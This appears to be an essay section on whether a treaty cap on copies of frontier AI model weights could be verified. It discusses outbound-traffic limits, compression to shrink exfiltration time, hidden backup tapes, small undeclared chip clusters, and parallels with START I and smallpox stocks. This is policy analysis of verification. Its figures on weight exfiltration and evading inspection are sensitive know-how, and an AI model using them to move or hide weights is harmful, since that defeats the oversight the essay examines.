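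Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, had reached a similar view about a world like the one MAIM describes. A state with a model that can do AI research might need very little time to turn a small lead into a decisive one. Its rivals might therefore want it to delete that model and return to a weaker one, but Barnett and Scher say that verifying the deletion "appears difficult". The doubts that Barnett, Scher and Thiergart express about deletion are more convincing because all three wrote these works at MIRI, which wants an international halt to frontier AI and so has every reason to find verification workable.

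Therefore, if a cap began by ordering owners to reduce ten copies to two, nobody would know how to verify that they had.

### Ruling out undeclared copies

If inspectors cannot search the world for hidden copies, they might instead confine the weights to the data center where they were trained, and perhaps a few other known sites. Security there would have to be strong enough to stop the owner, as well as thieves, from removing them. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to know where a model is running. They estimated in 2024 that the necessary security would take one to five years to develop.

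An outbound limit, which restricts how much data can leave a facility in a given time, would be essential to the arrangement. On an unrestricted 10-gigabit line, a 1-terabyte model can leave in about 13 minutes. If the facility may send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same file takes 100 days. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights, to protect them against theft.

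Compression weakens these limits. Companies compress models to cut running costs, but those models must still answer users quickly. Someone who only wants to move the file can compress it much further and repair the damage later with a little extra training. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model 16-fold this way with little loss of quality. Their results suggest that larger models may compress even better, but they did not test a frontier model.

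| Permitted outbound data | Time for a 1 TB model to leave | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 TB a day | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 6 days |
| 1 GB a day | 2.7 years | 2 months |

The limit also has to allow for the facility's legitimate work. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user who receives only text gets about ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 10 gigabytes a day would serve about 330,000 users. A service with 30 million daily users would need some 900 gigabytes a day, nearly the size of the model. Inspectors would then have to measure the traffic and also examine it to check that it consisted of answers to users.

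The limit on outbound traffic can be much tighter for a model without customers. Suppose a 2-terabyte model stays valuable for a year and its owner could compress it 16-fold. Inspectors would have to limit outbound traffic to about 340 megabytes a day to keep a whole copy from leaving in that year. That would still let 11,000 employees read ten pages each per day. An outbound limit therefore suits unreleased models, which a cap would most need to cover.

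An owner would help enforce a limit on outbound data meant to stop thieves, but it would be the suspect if the limit were used to verify a cap on copies. Because the owner runs the network and employs the guards, the rival would have to check the equipment on every cable and search people at the door for cartridges. Even then, the limit would catch only whole files, since a 32-byte key could leave in a single message.

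Inspectors are very unlikely to find copies outside the monitored buildings without a tip. An agreement could allow challenge inspections, in which one side names a place and the other must open it at short notice. These work best for things that are hard to move, and someone could carry out a cartridge before the inspectors got inside. Inspectors would probably learn more from records and staff. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews on neutral ground and protection for whistleblowers, including guaranteed asylum. They think governments could arrange both within a year.

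They also suggest that two governments could build an AI inspector that reads a developer's code and logs and reports only whether it has found a violation. This would ease the worry that foreign inspectors are spies. But both sides would have to trust the system and be sure that the developer couldn't manipulate it, and it could examine only the records it received.

Insiders are probably the best source of information about hidden copies, but it takes very few people to keep one. Suppose that anyone who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. If five people know about a hidden backup tape, the chance that at least one reports it is about 5% a year and 40% over ten years. If the owner also prepares a secret data center to run the model and 200 people know, the chance rises to 87% in the first year. The figures are invented, but changing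 them would not change the conclusion that an idle backup is much easier to keep secret than a plan to use it.

A clean record of inspections would therefore reassure a rival very little. If a rival initially believes there is a 30% chance of a hidden copy, and inspectors would find such a copy only 20% of the time, a year without a discovery should lower the rival's estimate to about 26%. With a 90% detection rate, the estimate should fall to about 4%, but no published method comes near that rate for a tape on a shelf.

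Specialists in verifying AI agreements have mostly focused on what they can observe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only large-scale development and deployment. That scope includes a rule about 90% of a model's training data but may exclude a rule about all of it, because someone could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing. A strict cap on copies would have the same weakness, since copying a file takes almost no computing.

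### Spare missiles under START I

Arms control has dealt with hidden spares before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) to reduce their long-range nuclear forces, and it was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. Some missiles traveled on trucks and trains, so satellites could not reliably track them. Each side also had missiles that were not on launchers, which are the closest equivalent to backup copies of model weights.

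The treaty capped these spare mobile missiles at 250 for each side, and other rules supported the cap. Each mobile missile had a unique identifier, and neither side could base its strategic weapons abroad or have more than 50 storage and repair sites for long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, the two sides exchanged data every six months on the number and location of their missiles, including the spares. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that each side could inspect the other at short notice and that the Americans could monitor Russia's production of mobile missiles. American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and watched what left through the gate.

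*START I: Article by Article Legal Analysis* explains that the owner of a mobile missile had to give 30 days' notice before destroying it. Inspectors measured the missile, read its identifier and watched the owner burn, blow up or cut apart the main pieces.

All this depended on missiles being large and slow to make. New missiles could come only from factories whose locations the inspectors knew, whereas any server with a tape drive can copy model weights. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Under an earlier treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for a second copy of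 a file.

START I put no limit on spare missiles for silos and submarines. A spare missile is little use without a launcher, and satellites could count silos and submarines. The negotiators capped spares only where the launchers were hard to watch. The same reasoning would favor counting the chips that run AI models over counting copies of their weights.

### Forgotten vials of smallpox

Smallpox virus is more like model weights than missiles are, because a laboratory with one vial can grow more. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since the mid-1980s, only two laboratories have had permission to keep the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams inspect safety at both.

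In July 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found six vials labeled as smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. Tests found live virus in two of them. Nobody seems to have hidden the vials. They had sat there for decades, in one of the two countries trusted to keep track of the virus.

The Soviet Union, the other official custodian, did worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons program who moved to the United States in 1992, later said the program had produced large quantities of smallpox virus as a weapon. Outsiders learned this mainly from people who left the program, not from inspections of the official stock.

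AI developers would also lose track of copies, as happened with the smallpox vials found in Maryland. Thiergart reported that in 2025 some weights were still on researchers' own laptops. The American authorities tested the vials, told the WHO and destroyed them, and no other government took the find as a sign that the United States planned to use smallpox. A rival that was already considering sabotage might be more suspicious of an undeclared copy of a frontier model. A cap would therefore need a procedure for reporting stray copies without penalty, but cheats would use it too, by declaring a hidden tape as a stray when they feared exposure.

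The two-laboratory rule has still been worthwhile because it reduces the number of places from which the virus could escape by accident, even if some vials are never found. A missed copy matters more under MAIM, since one surviving copy is enough to restore the model.

### Starting the cap with new models

An agreement could avoid the problem of old hidden copies by covering only models whose training began after it took effect, in buildings that inspectors had monitored from the first day. Owners might still have any number of older models on tape, but those would lose value as newer models overtook them.

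Hidden copies might lose their advantage quickly. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind the best public ones, then within eight months a hidden copy of today's best public model would be no better than a model anyone can download for free. A secret model a year ahead of the public ones would lose its advantage within 20 months. States could treat the first year or two of the agreement as a transition and rely on the cap only afterward.

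A cap on copies can rely on old copies going out of date only if AI keeps advancing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times that many. Under such a treaty, nobody could legally train a successor to the best existing models, so a hidden copy of one would remain among the most capable models for years and might become more valuable as declared copies disappeared. MAIM's supporters hope to slow the AI race, and if they succeeded, hidden copies would take longer to go out of date.

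The monitoring would also have to be ready before training began. Barnett warns that if inspectors arrive after a model exists, someone may already have taken the weights out. During training, inspectors would have to follow every checkpoint and every transfer to the machines that run the model for reinforcement learning. An owner who wanted to cheat would need to succeed only once in a run lasting months. Still, watching a few buildings for a few months is far easier than searching a country for a cartridge.

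### Counting chips instead of copies

The other option is to verify the chips needed to run the copies instead of the copies themselves. AI chips are expensive physical objects. A handful of factories make nearly all of the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, chips could report their own location.

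The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory.

Sixteen H100 chips are too few to train a frontier model but may be enough to run one. At 80 gigabytes each, they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the files of Kimi K2, which total about 959 gigabytes. An owner with a hidden copy of a similar model could run it on a cluster that the treaty doesn't require it to declare. Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. Governments would then have to monitor even small groups of chips, so Barnett concludes that it would be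 far cheaper never to train such a model.

The threshold is less of a problem for MAIM, because a bid for dominance would need a huge number of AIs. Running 10,000 copies on 16 chips each would take 160,000 H100s. A great power could afford the roughly $5 billion needed to split them among 10,000 small clusters, but it would have to acquire the chips without anyone noticing that so many had gone missing, whereas it could hide a backup copy on tape without buying any chips.

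Inspectors can locate chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are running. They would want to confirm that a large data center was running only declared models, and Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to do this. Sealed devices attached to the chips could record samples of their memory, or inspectors could repeat some of the declared work on a computer both sides trust. If neither side trusts these methods, Barnett suggests that owners could, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. This would be convincing, but the owners would lose the use of their chips.

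Chip monitoring has its own weaknesses. Smugglers already move chips across borders without records, states may refuse to open military data centers, and a government that expects an agreement might stockpile chips before signing. Smaller clusters will also be able to do more as methods improve. But inspectors would be looking for thousands of heavy machines that use a lot of electricity, and in that respect their task resembles those that START I's inspectors managed.

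If chip monitoring works, a cap on copies adds little in most cases. After a strike on its data centers, an owner with a surviving backup tape would still need new chips, and the rival would see them arrive. If hackers deleted the weights, a cap that worked perfectly would force a large project to spend about two months retraining. If inspectors couldn't verify the cap, the attacker would not know whether it had gained those two months.

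A cap would matter more if the agreement collapsed. Suppose two states had deleted their most dangerous models and agreed to let each other monitor their chips. If one state then expelled the inspectors and had to retrain its model, the other would have about two months to respond. With a hidden copy, the first state could load the model within hours. Chip monitoring would reveal the expulsion but not the copy, so a cautious rival would have to plan as if one existed.
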